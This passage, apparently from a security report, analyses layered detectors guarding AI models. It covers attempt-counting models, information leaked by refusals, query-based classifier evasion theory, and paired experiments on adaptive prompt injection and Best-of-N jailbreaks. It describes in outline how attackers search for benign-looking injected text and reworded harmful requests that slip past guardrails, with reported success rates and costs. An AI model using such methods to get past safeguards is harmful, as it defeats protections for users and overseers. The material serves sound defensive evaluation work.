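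Lohn also considers an extreme case in which each layer blocks the first attempt against it, after which the attacker knows exactly how to beat it. Beating $n$ layers then takes $2n$ attempts, or eight for four layers.

The model changes what a defender should spend money on. A single detector that misses 1 in 10,000 attacks has the same miss rate as the four layers combined, but it blocks Lohn's learning attacker an average of 9,999 times before an attack succeeds, while the four layers do so 36 times. Halving each layer's miss rate raises that number to 76, which is slightly higher than it would be with twice as many layers. Strong layers also matter more than the average miss rate suggests. In Lohn's example, two layers that each miss 2% of attacks block the attacker 98 times, but layers that miss 1% and 3% do so 131 times.

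The single detector's advantage depends on the assumption that the attacker learns nothing while working on a layer. Each try at a layer has the same chance of success, however many have failed before it. An attacker who could learn from near misses would need fewer attempts and might beat the single detector far sooner.

### What the model takes for granted

The fall from 9,999 to 36 depends on conditions that are easier to meet in a computer network, Lohn's subject, than in a detection stack.

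The argument holds only if the attacker keeps the progress made so far. A stolen password works until someone changes it, and a disguise that fools a classifier works until the developer retrains it. This is a reasonable assumption for an afternoon of attempts against a stack that changes every few months.

The attacker also has to be able to beat the layers one at a time, which requires knowing when an attempt got past the first layer and failed at the second. If the system returns the same refusal whichever layer blocked the attempt, the attacker can't tell which part of it to keep. Lohn's formula therefore suits an attacker who is told which layer blocked each attempt or can work it out indirectly.

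Finally, beating one layer must not undo the progress against another. An intruder can keep a password while working on the next barrier, but an attacker on a detection stack has to get a single text past every layer. Wording that gets past the input classifier may lead the model to give an answer that the output classifier catches.

The result largely holds even if setbacks of this kind are common. Suppose that each time the attacker beats a layer after the first, there is an even chance that the change sends the attacker back to the start. The expected number of blocked attempts in the four-layer example rises from 36 to 205, which is still about a fiftieth of 9,999. If every change that beat one layer disturbed the others, the attacker would again have to wait for a single attempt that happened to beat every layer.

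### How many bits a block carries

Information theory gives a way to measure how much an attacker can learn from a reply. A reply that had probability $P$ carries $\log_2(1/P)$ bits, so unlikely replies carry more. The average over all possible replies is

$$H = \sum_i P_i \log_2 \frac{1}{P_i}$$

A fair coin toss carries one bit. The figures below are arithmetic on the four-layer example, not measurements of a real system.

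With bare feedback, the stack blocks an attempt with probability 0.9999 and passes it with probability 0.0001. The average is

$$0.9999\log_2\frac{1}{0.9999} + 0.0001\log_2\frac{1}{0.0001} \approx 0.00014 + 0.00133 \approx 0.0015 \text{ bits}$$

About nine tenths of the information an attacker can expect from an attempt comes from the rare case in which it passes, and by then the search is over. A block on its own carries only 0.00014 bits, because the attacker was almost certain to be blocked.

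Blocks fall into four kinds, according to which layer stopped the attempt. Each layer stops 90% of the attempts that reach it.

| Reply | Probability | Bits if it occurs | Contribution to the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocked by layer 1 | 0.9 | 0.15 | 0.137 |
| Blocked by layer 2 | 0.09 | 3.47 | 0.313 |
| Blocked by layer 3 | 0.009 | 6.80 | 0.061 |
| Blocked by layer 4 | 0.0009 | 10.12 | 0.009 |
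| Passed | 0.0001 | 13.29 | 0.001 |

The contributions add up to 0.52 bits per attempt, about 350 times as much as bare feedback provides. More than half of this information comes from blocks by the second layer, from which the attacker learns that something in the attempt got past the first.

These averages are upper limits on the information the attacker can use. Knowing which layer blocked an attempt helps only if the attacker can change one part of the attempt without changing the rest. If every change unpredictably altered the results at all four layers, 0.52 bits would be no more useful than 0.0015 bits.

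### Needles and combination locks

A combination lock with four dials of ten digits has the same probabilities as the example, since a random setting of each dial is right one time in ten. If the lock only opens or stays shut, a wrong combination rules out only itself. Researchers who study search algorithms call this problem Needle. *Complexity Theory for Discrete Black-Box Optimization Heuristics* (2018), a survey, reports that no method does better than trying possibilities at random without repeating any. This takes an average of $(|S|+1)/2$ attempts, where $|S|$ is the number of possibilities. For the lock, the average is about 5,000 attempts, half as many as random guessing with repeats would take.

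Longer combinations soon become impractical to find by trial. *Choosing the Right Algorithm With Hints From Complexity Theory* (2021) gives the average number of attempts needed to find a hidden string of $n$ binary digits as $2^{n-1}+0.5$. This applies to hill climbing, evolutionary algorithms and every other method that relies only on replies to its attempts. Twenty digits would take about 524,000 attempts on average.

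If the lock also shows the first wrong dial from the left, the attacker can turn that dial until it is right, which takes 4.5 wrong settings on average. All four dials then take an average of 18 wrong attempts instead of about 5,000. That is half of Lohn's 36 because this attacker never repeats a setting.

In LeadingOnes, the corresponding problem for binary strings, each reply gives the number of correct digits before the first mistake. *Faster Black-Box Algorithms Through Higher Arity Operators* (2010) cites a proof that the number of attempts needed grows only in proportion to the string's length, $n$. With 20 digits, correcting the first wrong digit each time takes 11 attempts on average and never more than 21. Even if the order in which the digits are checked is also secret, a number of attempts proportional to $n\log n$ is enough.

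A very strict detector that reveals only whether an attempt was blocked resembles Needle, as long as the attacker can't produce near misses. If the attacker also learns which layer blocked the attempt, the problem becomes more like LeadingOnes, because a block by the third layer shows that the attempt got past the first two.

Kaneko and Baldwin (2025), in *Bits Leaked per Query*, convert bits into a minimum number of attempts. They measure the leak as the mutual information between a reply and whatever the attacker wants to find out, which counts only the relevant part of the reply. If the attacker must identify one of $K$ equally likely possibilities with an error rate of at most $\varepsilon$, and no reply leaks more than $I$ bits at any stage, then

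$$N \geq \frac{(1-\varepsilon)\log_2 K - 1}{I}$$

For the lock, $K$ is 10,000, and an error rate of 5% makes the numerator about 11.6 bits. The attacker would need at least 23 attempts if every reply revealed 0.52 bits, and at least about 7,900 if every reply revealed 0.0015 bits. In practice each reply reveals more as the attacker rules out settings, so these figures are only a rough guide.

Kaneko and Baldwin lead with a simpler bound, $\log_2(1/\varepsilon)/I$, which they also apply to yes-or-no questions, where it doesn't hold in general. A single reply that revealed the answer would leak one bit and settle the question, yet the formula gives a minimum of ten attempts for an error rate of 1 in 1,000. The version for $K$ possibilities avoids this problem and rests on Fano's inequality, a standard result in information theory.

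### Searching along the boundary

A reply that shows only whether an attempt passed carries little information when a block is almost certain. If the attacker can construct attempts with an even chance of passing, each reply carries a full bit, about 700 times as much as in the four-layer example. *Adversarial Learning* (Lowd and Meek, 2005) showed how an attacker could do this against simple classifiers such as the spam filters of the time.

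The attacker in this model makes membership queries, submitting inputs of their choice and learning only whether the classifier labels each one malicious. They start with one input that the classifier blocks and one that it passes. Each input has a cost, which is how much the attacker loses by using it instead of their ideal input. A spammer's ideal is the most persuasive sales message, and every altered word weakens it.

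The attacker tries to find a passing input whose cost is close to the lowest possible, using a number of queries that is polynomial in $n$, the number of features the classifier measures. A polynomial number grows no faster than some fixed power of $n$, such as $n^2$ or $n^3$. With 20 features, $n^2$ is 400, while the exponential $2^n$ is over a million.

Lowd and Meek study linear classifiers, which block an input if a weighted sum of its features exceeds a threshold. The simplest probes apply the same test to a model's activations.

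When features can take any value, the attacker changes the blocked input into the passing one, one feature at a time, until the label flips. With $n$ features, this takes at most $n$ queries and leaves two inputs on opposite sides of the boundary that differ in one feature. Testing the midpoint halves the gap between them, so 20 such queries narrow it by a factor of about a million. Similar searches along the other features give their relative weights, and the attacker then changes only the feature with the most effect for its cost. Lowd and Meek prove that this method can get within any chosen factor $1+\varepsilon$ of the lowest cost with polynomially many queries.

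Many spam filters instead use yes-or-no features, such as whether a word is present, so an attacker has no midpoint to try and learning the classifier is much harder. Lowd and Meek prove that even deciding whether a particular feature can change the outcome is NP-complete, so no efficient method is known.

Evading the same classifier remains easy as long as the attacker counts every change equally. The attacker starts from the passing input, undoes any change that isn't needed, replaces two changes with one wherever the result still passes, and stops when neither step works. The final input has at most twice as many changes as necessary. If an alternative with fewer than half as many changes existed, its most useful change would do more to get the input past the classifier than the two weakest current changes combined, so the attacker could have made another replacement.

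Lowd and Meek tried this on two filters they had trained on 500,000 Hotmail messages. In the typical run, the attacker disguised the message with at most 17% more changes than the minimum. The median number of queries ranged from 9,000 to 261,000, depending on the filter and the list of words the simulated attacker could use, and the longest run took nearly 6.5 million. In 16% of runs against one filter and 28% against the other, the attacker could not start, because it never found a pair of inputs on opposite sides of the boundary.

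These numbers are large for a theory of efficient attack, and even the lowest median exceeds the 6,900 attempts that give even odds against four independent layers. But the attacker was looking for a nearly ideal message, which is harder than finding one that passes, and Lowd and Meek designed the algorithm to be easy to analyze rather than to use few attempts.

They also describe a classifier that defeats every efficient search. It passes exactly two inputs, and the attacker knows only the less useful one. As in Needle, finding the other takes a lucky guess or an exponentially long search. No developer could sell such a filter, because it would block nearly all legitimate messages. A usable detector has to pass many harmless texts, and the attacker can start a search from these. The detector could still be like Needle for harmful requests if the few that pass are scattered at random, with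 no gradual path leading to them.

### Ruling out a whole region

*Query Strategies for Evading Convex-Inducing Classifiers* (Nelson, Rubinstein and colleagues, 2010) extended these results to classifiers with curved boundaries. The extension requires only that either the blocked inputs or the passing inputs form a convex set, meaning that a straight line between any two members stays inside the set. Linear classifiers meet this condition, and so do detectors that flag anything outside a sphere of normal behaviour.

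When the blocked set is convex, the classifier blocks every input that lies between blocked inputs. The attacker has an ideal input, which the classifier blocks, and measures distance from it by adding up the changes to each of $D$ features. The inputs within distance $C$ form a diamond around the ideal, with $2D$ corners that each change a single feature. The attacker queries the corners. If one passes, the attacker has an evasion at distance $C$. If the classifier blocks them all, it also blocks the rest of the diamond, so every evasion must be farther than $C$ from the ideal.

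In this case, a few thousand blocks can rule out an infinite number of inputs. The attacker then tries a cost between the highest one ruled out and the lowest one known to work, and repeats until the two are close.

If reaching the desired precision takes $L$ rounds of halving, this method needs at most $2DL$ queries. Nelson and colleagues reduce this to the order of $L+\sqrt{L}\,D$ and prove that any method that guarantees success needs at least $\max(D, L)$ queries. With 1,000 features, a known evasion that might cost up to 1,000 times the minimum, and a target within 1% of the minimum, $L$ is 10. Their bound is then about 18,000 queries, and the lower limit is 1,000.

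If the passing set is the convex one, checking the corners is no longer enough, because the diamond can touch the passing set between them. Nelson and colleagues instead take a random walk inside the passing set to estimate its centre, then cut away the side farther from the attacker's preferred input. Each cut very probably removes at least a third of the remaining volume. The method needs a number of cuts proportional to $D$, about $D$ samples per cut and about $D^3$ steps per sample, or about $D^5$ queries in total, ignoring logarithmic factors.

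This second result also applies to some stacks, though the paper doesn't discuss this. Suppose every layer is a linear detector and all the layers score the same features. The inputs that pass a single layer lie on one side of a flat boundary, and the inputs that pass every layer form the overlap of those regions, which is convex. The $D^5$ bound therefore applies to the whole stack. The number of layers doesn't appear in the bound, though extra layers can increase the logarithmic factors by shrinking the passing set. The attacker also doesn't need to know which layer blocked an input. Adding layers therefore doesn't necessarily multiply the work of an attacker who can search. The argument doesn't cover an input classifier combined with an output classifier, because they score different texts.

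### Evasion is cheaper than reconstruction

An attacker can evade a detector without first building an accurate copy of it. Nelson and colleagues point out that, for convex sets in general, reconstructing the boundary can take a number of queries that grows exponentially with the number of features, while their evasion methods need only a polynomial number.

Evading a classifier requires less knowledge than reconstructing it. After any series of queries, many possible classifiers remain consistent with the replies. Reconstruction requires the attacker to rule out nearly all the wrong ones, including those that differ from the real classifier only on inputs the attacker will never send. An attacker who only wants to evade the classifier needs one input that is a good evasion for every remaining candidate, and may know almost nothing about the rest of the boundary.

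An attacker can get past a detector by finding one input it misses, without learning how the detector works. Keeping the design secret may stop anyone from copying the detector, but it gives little assurance that nobody can evade it.

### Where the theory stops

These proofs concern inputs that are lists of numbers, with a cost for changing each one. Text has no equally natural measure. Adding the word "not" is a tiny edit that reverses a sentence, while a complete paraphrase may leave the meaning alone. The choice of measure can decide whether the search is feasible. If the blocked set is convex and the attacker measures cost by straight-line distance instead of adding up the changes, Nelson and colleagues prove that finding an evasion within a factor $1+\varepsilon$ of the lowest cost can take at least

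$$\left(\frac{(1+\varepsilon)^2}{(1+\varepsilon)^2-1}\right)^{(D-2)/2}$$

queries. For 1,000 features and an evasion that costs at most twice the minimum, that is more than $10^{62}$.

This number is little reassurance to a defender because it applies only to an attacker who insists on a nearly minimal change. Someone trying to get a harmful answer from a chatbot will usually accept any wording that works. Nelson and colleagues also show that the difficulty disappears if the attacker accepts a change more than about $\sqrt{D}$ times as large as the minimum, where $D$ is the number of features. For 1,000 features, that is about 32 times.

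The attacker in these proofs can also submit any list of feature values. A real attacker has to submit a text, which the detector converts into features. Finding a text that produces a desired set of features is generally hard, and the attacker may not know what the features are.

Both papers assume a fixed classifier that always gives the same reply to the same input. Random replies would mislead a search that relies on each answer, and updating the classifier can make earlier answers obsolete. Lowd and Meek leave open whether knowledge that defeats a classifier now will still be useful later, and Nelson and colleagues ask the same about detectors that adapt while an attacker queries them. Experiments are needed to determine whether defenders can benefit from randomizing or hiding feedback.

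A worst-case bound is also a poor guide to how hard a particular system is to evade. A method that needs $D^5$ queries counts as efficient in theory, but with 1,000 features that is $10^{15}$ queries, which would take about 30 million years at one query a second. The lower bounds are no more reliable, since they describe the hardest classifier in a family and the one a developer has deployed may be far easier. Modern detectors are mostly neural networks, and nobody has shown that their blocked or passing inputs form convex sets, so neither kind of bound applies to them directly.

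The proofs also don't account for a defender who might notice the queries. Nelson and colleagues note that their attacker's queries spread out from the forbidden input, which makes the intention easy to infer, but they set this problem aside to analyse the best possible attack. Lohn, by contrast, thinks layers that fail one after another are useful only if the defender has some chance of detecting the attacker before the last one fails.

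## Experiments that test the same defence against fixed and adaptive attacks

The proofs about attackers who search do not cover neural networks, so researchers need experiments to measure how much an adaptive attacker gains against the detectors that developers use. In the basic paired test, they run a fixed set of attacks against a defence, then let an adaptive attacker pursue the same goals against the unchanged defence, and compare the two success rates.

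The comparison also needs the adaptive attacker's success rate against the same model with no defence. If the attacker succeeds 90% of the time against the defended model, the defence has achieved nothing if the undefended rate is also 90%, and a little if the undefended rate is 100%.

Paired tests also tend to change two things at once, because the adaptive attacker learns from earlier attempts and usually gets far more of them. By the compounding formula, extra attempts raise the success rate even if the attacker learns nothing. A large gap between the fixed and adaptive success rates therefore shows that a defence fails against the combination of extra attempts and learning. Measuring the effect of each requires experiments that vary the number of attempts and the feedback separately.

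### Twelve published defences

In October 2025, Nasr and colleagues from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other organizations tested twelve published defences. For most of them, the developers had reported attack success rates near zero.

The team used four kinds of attack. Gradient attacks used a model's internal parameters to calculate which changes to an input would help the attack. Reinforcement learning trained an attacking model by rewarding it for promising attempts. In search attacks, a language model rewrote the most promising earlier attempts. Human attacks came from a competition with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes. The team chose the attacks it thought most likely to work against each defence and checked the successes by hand.

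Six of the defences change the prompt or the model. Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching try to keep the model focused on the user's request instead of on instructions hidden in other text. As few as 1% of the benchmark's fixed attacks succeeded against them, compared with more than 95% of adaptive ones. Adaptive attacks succeeded 98% of the time against RPO, which adds an optimized safety prompt. The other three defences train the model on examples of attacks. Adaptive attackers beat Circuit Breakers in 100% of cases and StruQ in every case the team tried. They beat MetaSecAlign in 96% of cases, although its developers had reported a 2% success rate for fixed attacks.

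Two more defences depend on something the attacker doesn't know. Data Sentinel checks whether an input stops a model from repeating a hidden key, and the attackers got past it every time. MELON runs the model a second time on a different task and raises an alarm if the same actions appear in both runs. The search attack beat MELON in 76% of cases when the attacker knew nothing about the defence and in 95% when the attacker knew its full design.

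The remaining four are detectors. Nasr and colleagues tested them on AgentDojo, a public benchmark in which a model with access to tools handles tasks such as email and travel while an attacker plants instructions in the data. The fixed attack is a standard template that comes with the benchmark. The search attacker could make up to 800 attempts at each goal, and after each one it received the detector's decision and confidence score. The table gives the results with Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro as the guarded model.

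| Detector | Fixed attack | Adaptive search | Median attempts to first success | User tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 13 | 74% |
| PromptGuard | 26% | 94% | 21 | 72% |
| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 22 | 59% |
| Protect AI | 15% | 90% | 30 | 39% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 46 | 39% |

PIGuard is the clearest case of a defence that works well against a fixed attack but fails against an adaptive one. PromptGuard and Model Armor barely reduced the success of the fixed attack, so the high success rates of adaptive attacks against them are less surprising.

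The detectors slowed the attacker down. For goals that the attacker reached, the median number of attempts before the first success rose from 13 to between 21 and 46. But with Protect AI or PIGuard in place, the model completed only about half as many user tasks as before. Nasr and colleagues doubt that the remaining resistance would last if someone tuned these detectors to a tolerable false-alarm rate.

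The figures of 90% and above do not hold for every model. The fixed attack never succeeded against OpenAI's GPT-5 Mini, even with no defence, so a fixed test would have given every detector a perfect score. The adaptive attacker beat the undefended GPT-5 Mini 75% of the time. PIGuard reduced that to 49% and Model Armor to 56%, while PromptGuard left it at 75%. With Protect AI, which the team tested on a slightly different set of goals, the attacker succeeded 81% of the time.

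The detectors missed many of the successful injections because the texts contained nothing obviously harmful. They resembled routine notes in real inboxes and calendars, so a detector that blocked them would also have to block many harmless notes. An adaptive attacker can deliberately search for such texts.

### People against automated search

The human competition and the automated search attack had 29 scenarios in common, each pairing a defence with a model. The search attack succeeded in 69% of them within 800 attempts, and the human participants together succeeded in all 29.

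The human figure doesn't mean that a person is a better attacker than a program, because it counts a scenario as beaten if anyone beat it. Up to several hundred people tried each scenario, while the search ran once without restarting. Only three people attempted all 29 scenarios. The best succeeded in 75%, and the search did better than the other two. The 100% figure is also hard to reconcile with some published tables, which list success rates of 0.0% for a few combinations of model and defence, unless those rates were slightly above zero and rounded down.

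The participants did not know that a defence might be in place, so they beat these systems with less information than security researchers usually assume an attacker has. Their results also show that how well a defence appears to work depends on the measure. On one version of Gemini, 11.1% of submissions succeeded without MELON and 0.4% with it. MELON apparently stopped most individual attempts, but the participants still got past it 69 times across all the models.

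### How much of this applies to stacks

Nasr and colleagues write that their attacks continued to work "even when multiple guardrails are combined", but they give no numbers for this. They evaluated each defence on its own, and their appendices contain no test of several detectors in a row.

The closest results to a test of stacked detection layers are for detectors guarding MetaSecAlign, a version of the open model Llama 3.3 70B trained to resist prompt injection. An attack has to get past both the detector and the model's training. The team also tested the same detectors with ordinary Llama, so comparing the two sets of results shows how much the model's training added.

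| Detector | Success, ordinary Llama | Success, trained Llama | Median attempts, ordinary | Median attempts, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 96% | 14 | 37 |
| PromptGuard | 99% | 95% | 22 | 53.5 |
| Model Armor | 82% | 82% | 22 | 70 |
| Protect AI | 94% | 94% | 22 | 61 |
| PIGuard | 61% | 64% | 45 | 93 |

The training made almost no difference to how many goals the attacker eventually reached, but it did increase the number of attempts needed. It raised the median by a factor of 2.6 on its own and by a factor of 2.1 to 3.2 behind a detector. The layers roughly multiplied the attacker's effort, as the argument for stacking predicts, but by two or three instead of the ten or more that defenders hope for. If a third and fourth layer each tripled the median again, an attacker facing all four would still need only several hundred attempts.

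That projection is speculative because the medians leave out every goal the attacker failed to reach, which matters most for PIGuard, and because a deployed system would not normally reveal its detector's confidence score. Nasr and colleagues also gave the attacking model the target's responses and a score from 1 to 10 that another language model assigned to each attempt, so that it could learn from failures, which reveal almost nothing in a search like Needle.

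The researchers also deliberately used a lot of computing power, because they wanted to know whether each defence could fail, not how much computation that would take. They consider a defence insecure if a day's work on a cluster of processors can break it. That is the right standard for judging a claim of robustness, but a company that suspends accounts after repeated blocks might still care whether an attack takes 14 attempts or 93.

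### Google's evaluation of Gemini

*Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2025), from Google DeepMind, reports a cleaner comparison, which used the same three automated methods to produce both fixed and adaptive attacks. The researchers developed the fixed attacks against Gemini 2.0 with no defence, then tried them on the defended model. They developed the adaptive attacks with the defence already in place. Both processes used many queries, so the main difference was whether the attacker could adjust to the defence.

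The attacker in these tests tried to make Gemini copy a user's passport number into a shared calendar event. The researchers scored each attack on conversations they had not used to develop it. The table shows the highest success rate among the three methods.

| Defence | Fixed | Adaptive |
|---|---|---|
| Examples of attacks in the prompt | 67.6% | 98.4% |
| Spotlighting | 75.2% | 82.4% |
| Paraphrasing the untrusted text | 77.4% | 95.2% |
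| Warning at the end of the prompt | 5.8% | 10.8% |
| Filter for improbable wording | 99.8% | 75.0% |
| Gemini checks its own response | 44.2% | 66.2% |
| Classifier given the untrusted text and the response | 68.2% | 14.8% |
| Classifier given the user's request and the response | 0.4% | 3.0% |

Adaptive attacks did better than fixed ones against six of the eight defences, but usually by much less than the jump from near zero to 90%. One reason is that the fixed attacks were already strong, since Google had just developed them against the same model. Individual attack methods could gain far more, and the success rate of one rose from 18% to 82% against Spotlighting.

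The adaptive attacks did worse than the fixed ones against the other two defences. Across all 24 pairings of a defence and a method, the adaptive rate was higher in 15, equal in one and lower in eight. Shi and colleagues suspect that some defences mislead the search without removing the weakness, so the search gets stuck even though an attack developed elsewhere would succeed. Earlier researchers found the same problem in image classifiers. A failed adaptive attack may therefore reflect a poor search, so testers should count the higher of the fixed and adaptive rates.

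Shi and colleagues then trained Gemini 2.5 on successful attacks. A fixed set of 1,799 prompts that had worked 92% of the time on Gemini 2.0 worked 18% of the time on the trained model. New adaptive attacks succeeded 53.6% of the time in an email scenario and 94.6% in the calendar scenario. These scenarios differ from those in the fixed set, so the comparison isn't exact, but the team acknowledges that it would have overestimated the model's robustness without the adaptive tests.

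The last experiment supports layering under adaptive attack, although it covers only one scenario and neither layer is a detector. The most effective attack method succeeded 94.6% of the time against the trained model, Gemini 2.5, and 10.8% of the time against Gemini 2.0 with a warning in its prompt. With the training and the warning together, the rate was 6.2%, somewhat lower than the 10.2% expected from multiplying the two separate rates. However, Gemini 2.5 is also more capable than Gemini 2.0 and may simply follow the warning better. The warning also has a drawback, because it tells the model not to disclose private data even when the user wants to share it.

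### When a new fixed set is enough

Sometimes a different fixed set of attacks is enough to defeat a defence. Zhang, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection*, tested two types of AI agents that operate websites for a user. Some agents work from screenshots alone, while others also receive a list of the buttons and fields on the page. The attacker displays a pop-up that looks like an ordinary notice, with a button that leads to a harmful page or download.

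The fixed attack used 180 pages for each type of agent. The adaptive attacker was a language model that knew how each defence worked but had no access to its internal parameters. It could test up to ten versions of each page against the defended agent, revising the page based on the defence's responses.

Adaptive attacks succeeded about 92% of the time on average for both types of agent. The fixed pages averaged 78% for agents that use only screenshots and 81% for the others, so adapting added only about 11 to 14 percentage points. Three of the detectors never flagged any of the fixed pages. Several of the same defences kept attack success close to zero on an older benchmark whose pop-ups state the harmful request openly. For most of these defences, switching from that benchmark to the fixed pages raised attack success more than adapting the attacks did.

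Adapting helped the attacker where the defence had worked on the fixed pages. Attack success against SnapGuard, a detector that relies mainly on how visually complex a screenshot is, rose from 16% to 81% for one type of agent and from 24% to 78% for the other. Against a defence that puts worked examples of caution in the prompt, attack success on the screenshot agent rose from 37% to 70%.

*Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) describes an evaluation by Jia and colleagues of Attention Tracker, a detector that examines a model's internal attention patterns. The detector separated attacks from harmless texts perfectly on standard benchmarks, but it missed 69% of attacks on a different fixed set and 100% under a simple adaptive attack. StruQ and SecAlign are defences that train the model, and their developers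 had reported attack success rates near zero. Jia and colleagues raised the rate to about 100% against StruQ on the same set and to 88% against SecAlign.

### Defences that restrict actions

If detectors fail because an attacker can always find wording that looks harmless, a defence that ignores wording might do better. Some developers of AI agents therefore limit what the agent can do. A program outside the model checks every proposed action against a set of rules and blocks a forbidden payment or email, no matter how persuasive the text that prompted it was.

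Narisetty and colleagues ran a paired test of one such system, Progent. Its checks are ordinary code, but a language model writes the rules and can loosen them during a task. The adaptive attack targeted that language model. The researchers used a small open model as the agent, took eight user tasks from each of three parts of AgentDojo, and ran everything three times.

Progent cut the fixed attack's success rate from 25.8% to 4.2% and also held up against the adaptive attack, which succeeded 2.6% of the time. These averages include one group of tasks in which no attack worked, even with no defence. The adaptive attack did slightly better than the fixed one in the banking tasks (3.7% against 1.9%) but worse in the workplace messaging tasks (4.2% against 10.8%).

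This is weak evidence that such defences can resist a determined attacker. The adaptive attack was a single handwritten template that did not change in response to blocks, and Narisetty and colleagues suggest that its softer wording may have made the agent itself less likely to obey. They caution that their low figure may reflect a weak attack as much as a strong defence. They also work for a company that builds security tools on this approach. With the defence in place, the share of user tasks completed under attack fell from 45% to 27%, and the system made about 15 times as many calls to a language model.

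CaMeL's developers reported that their stricter system allowed no successful injections of the kind it covers, with the agent completing 77% of tasks instead of 84%. Such a system plans its actions before it processes any untrusted text, so the text can't change the plan. Nasr and colleagues left systems like CaMeL out of their tests because the attacks were bound to fail in most of their scenarios. They add that this design works only for a limited range of tasks. An agent whose job is to read an email and do what it asks can't plan everything in advance.

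Some detectors may not share this weakness. The classifier that did best in Google's evaluation compared the user's request with Gemini's response and never processed the attacker's text. No attack method had a success rate above 3% against it. DeAction, a defence in the web-agent benchmark, also checks whether an action fits the user's task, but it examines a screenshot that includes the attacker's pop-up. Adaptive attacks on the screenshot agent raised the success rate against DeAction from 61% to 88%. The two tests differ in many other ways, and Shi and colleagues warn that the Google classifier may be overfitted to simple attacks that need only one extra action. Still, the results suggest that a detector is easier to beat when it examines content written by the attacker.

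This lesson is hard to apply to stopping a chatbot from explaining how to make a nerve agent. The attacker is the user who writes the request, and the harm is in the answer, so there is no payment or email to block. Narisetty and colleagues point out that restricting actions does not prevent harmful text. An output classifier is closest to the favourable case because the attacker can influence the answer only through the model, but none of these experiments tested one against jailbreaks.

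### Why a fixed set understates the risk

Developers have usually patched the weaknesses that a fixed set of old attacks exploited, so testing against that set mostly measures whether the patches work. Gemini 2.5's 18% on attacks from the previous generation is a fair measure of its patches, but it doesn't reliably indicate how well new attacks would do.

Developers also train on the same sets, or on attacks much like them. Zhang and colleagues retrained one detector on their own attack pages, and the attack success rate fell from about 90% to zero. The success rates before retraining match those for the fixed pages, which suggests they tested the detector on the pages it had trained on. When they replaced the attacks with legitimate notices in the same pop-ups, false alarms rose from 1.1% to 39% for one type of agent and 77% for the other. The detector seems to have learned to block the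 pop-ups regardless of their content.

The main problem with a fixed test set is that it measures an average miss rate, while security depends on the best attack available. If a detector blocks 990 of 1,000 recorded attacks, its miss rate is 1%, which is accurate for an attacker who picks from the list at random. But an attacker who finds one of the ten that pass, and can adapt it to other requests, will succeed nearly every time. Adding more recorded attacks makes the average more precise, but it still doesn't measure how often that attacker succeeds.

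Defenders reasonably reply that most people who misuse a chatbot copy a prompt from a website, try it a few times and give up, rather than running a search program as researchers do. A fixed set of attacks measures protection against these people, and it can also show when a new version of a defence is weaker than the last. Nasr and colleagues accept part of this, calling detectors a useful but limited component that can stop unsophisticated attacks.

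The reply is sound as long as the developer claims no more than that and keeps the set up to date. Casual attackers can become stronger by copying whatever a skilled attacker publishes. Zhang and colleagues took pages that had succeeded against one agent and tried them, unchanged, on agents built on two other models with the same defences. The pages worked in 84% to 95% of runs on average. Testing against a fixed set from last year is therefore a poor measure of how well a defence stops a casual attacker who has this year's best prompt.

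### What a sound test should report

A success rate means little without the attempt budget, the number of attempts the attacker could make at each goal. Experiments should also report attempts on substitute systems, because someone who develops an attack elsewhere may need only one attempt on the real target, and a limit on attempts there would not stop them.

The tester should then describe the feedback the attacker received, because a test that provides confidence scores can't substitute for one that reveals only that the system refused. The attacker's prior knowledge also matters, as the difference between 76% and 95% against MELON shows. Since designs leak, the result with full knowledge is safer to rely on, and reporting both would show how much the defence depends on secrecy.

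Testers should run several kinds of attack, because different methods found different weaknesses in Gemini's defences, and people beat systems that automated search could not. They should include attacks developed without the defence in place, and count a goal as reached if any attack reached it. They should also check successes by hand, because Nasr and colleagues found that their automated attackers sometimes learned to earn a high score without achieving the goal.

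When most defences eventually fail, the number of attempts, hours or dollars an attacker needs for a first success is more informative than a final success rate. Shi and colleagues put the cost of a highly successful attack on the undefended Gemini 2.0 Flash at less than $10. A median should come with the share of goals the attacker never reached, because leaving those goals out makes a strong defence look easier to beat than it is. The same figures for the undefended model show how much the defence added to the attacker's effort or spending.

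A test of a stack must pit the attacker against all the layers together, at the thresholds the developer intends to use. The tester should also measure false alarms at those thresholds, on both ordinary and difficult harmless cases. DeAction was among the few defences that reduced attacks in the web-agent benchmark, but with one type of agent it also raised an alarm in 43 of 60 runs on harmless pages.

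## Experiments that vary the number of attempts and the feedback

Defenders can limit the number of attempts to counter an adaptive attacker's retries, but they need a different defence, uniform refusals, to counter what the attacker learns between attempts.

### More attempts without learning

Best-of-N sampling isolates the effect of the number of attempts because the attacker does not use failed attempts to choose the next one. In *Best-of-N Jailbreaking*, Hughes, Price and colleagues (2024) had a program make random superficial changes to a harmful request and submit one version after another until the model gave a harmful answer. They used 159 requests from HarmBench and manually checked the answers that an automated judge had flagged.

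Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then one of the leading models, answered one of the 159 requests (0.6%) when each was asked once without changes. The success rate rose to 41% with 100 altered versions of each request and 78% with 10,000. Against GPT-4o, the attack had a success rate of 50% with 100 samples, which cost $9, and 89% with 10,000.

Later attempts achieved less than early ones. Between 100 and 10,000 attempts, the share of requests that Claude had not yet answered fell from 59% to 22%, so each tenfold increase removed about two fifths of what was left. The Beta model predicts this kind of slow decline when some goals are much harder than others. Hughes and colleagues fitted a similar curve,

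$$-\ln(\text{ASR@}N) = aN^{-b}$$

When the success rate is close to 1, the left side is nearly equal to the unbroken share, so the curve has the same form as the Beta law. Predictions of the success rate at the full budget of 7,200 or 10,000 samples, based on only the first 1,000, had an average error of 4.6 percentage points. They tended to be too low for the models that ended up with the highest rates.

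*Escaping Alignment* (2026) disputes that success follows a clean power law. Other researchers had reported that the curve becomes exponential when the number of attempts $N$ is large, and the paper attributes this to the limited number of requests in the test sets. Once the attacker makes far more attempts than the hardest request on a list needs, the unbroken share drops exponentially to zero, but a longer list would contain harder requests that are still unbroken. A fitted curve therefore depends partly on which requests were tested, and a developer shouldn't assume that it holds for harder ones.

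Most of the models in these experiments were defended only by their trained refusals, and the researchers switched off Gemini's optional safety filter. The closest thing to a stacked defence was Cygnet, a system from the security firm Gray Swan that combines a trained defence with others the firm does not disclose. The attack succeeded on 67% of requests to Cygnet after the researchers adjusted the system prompt.

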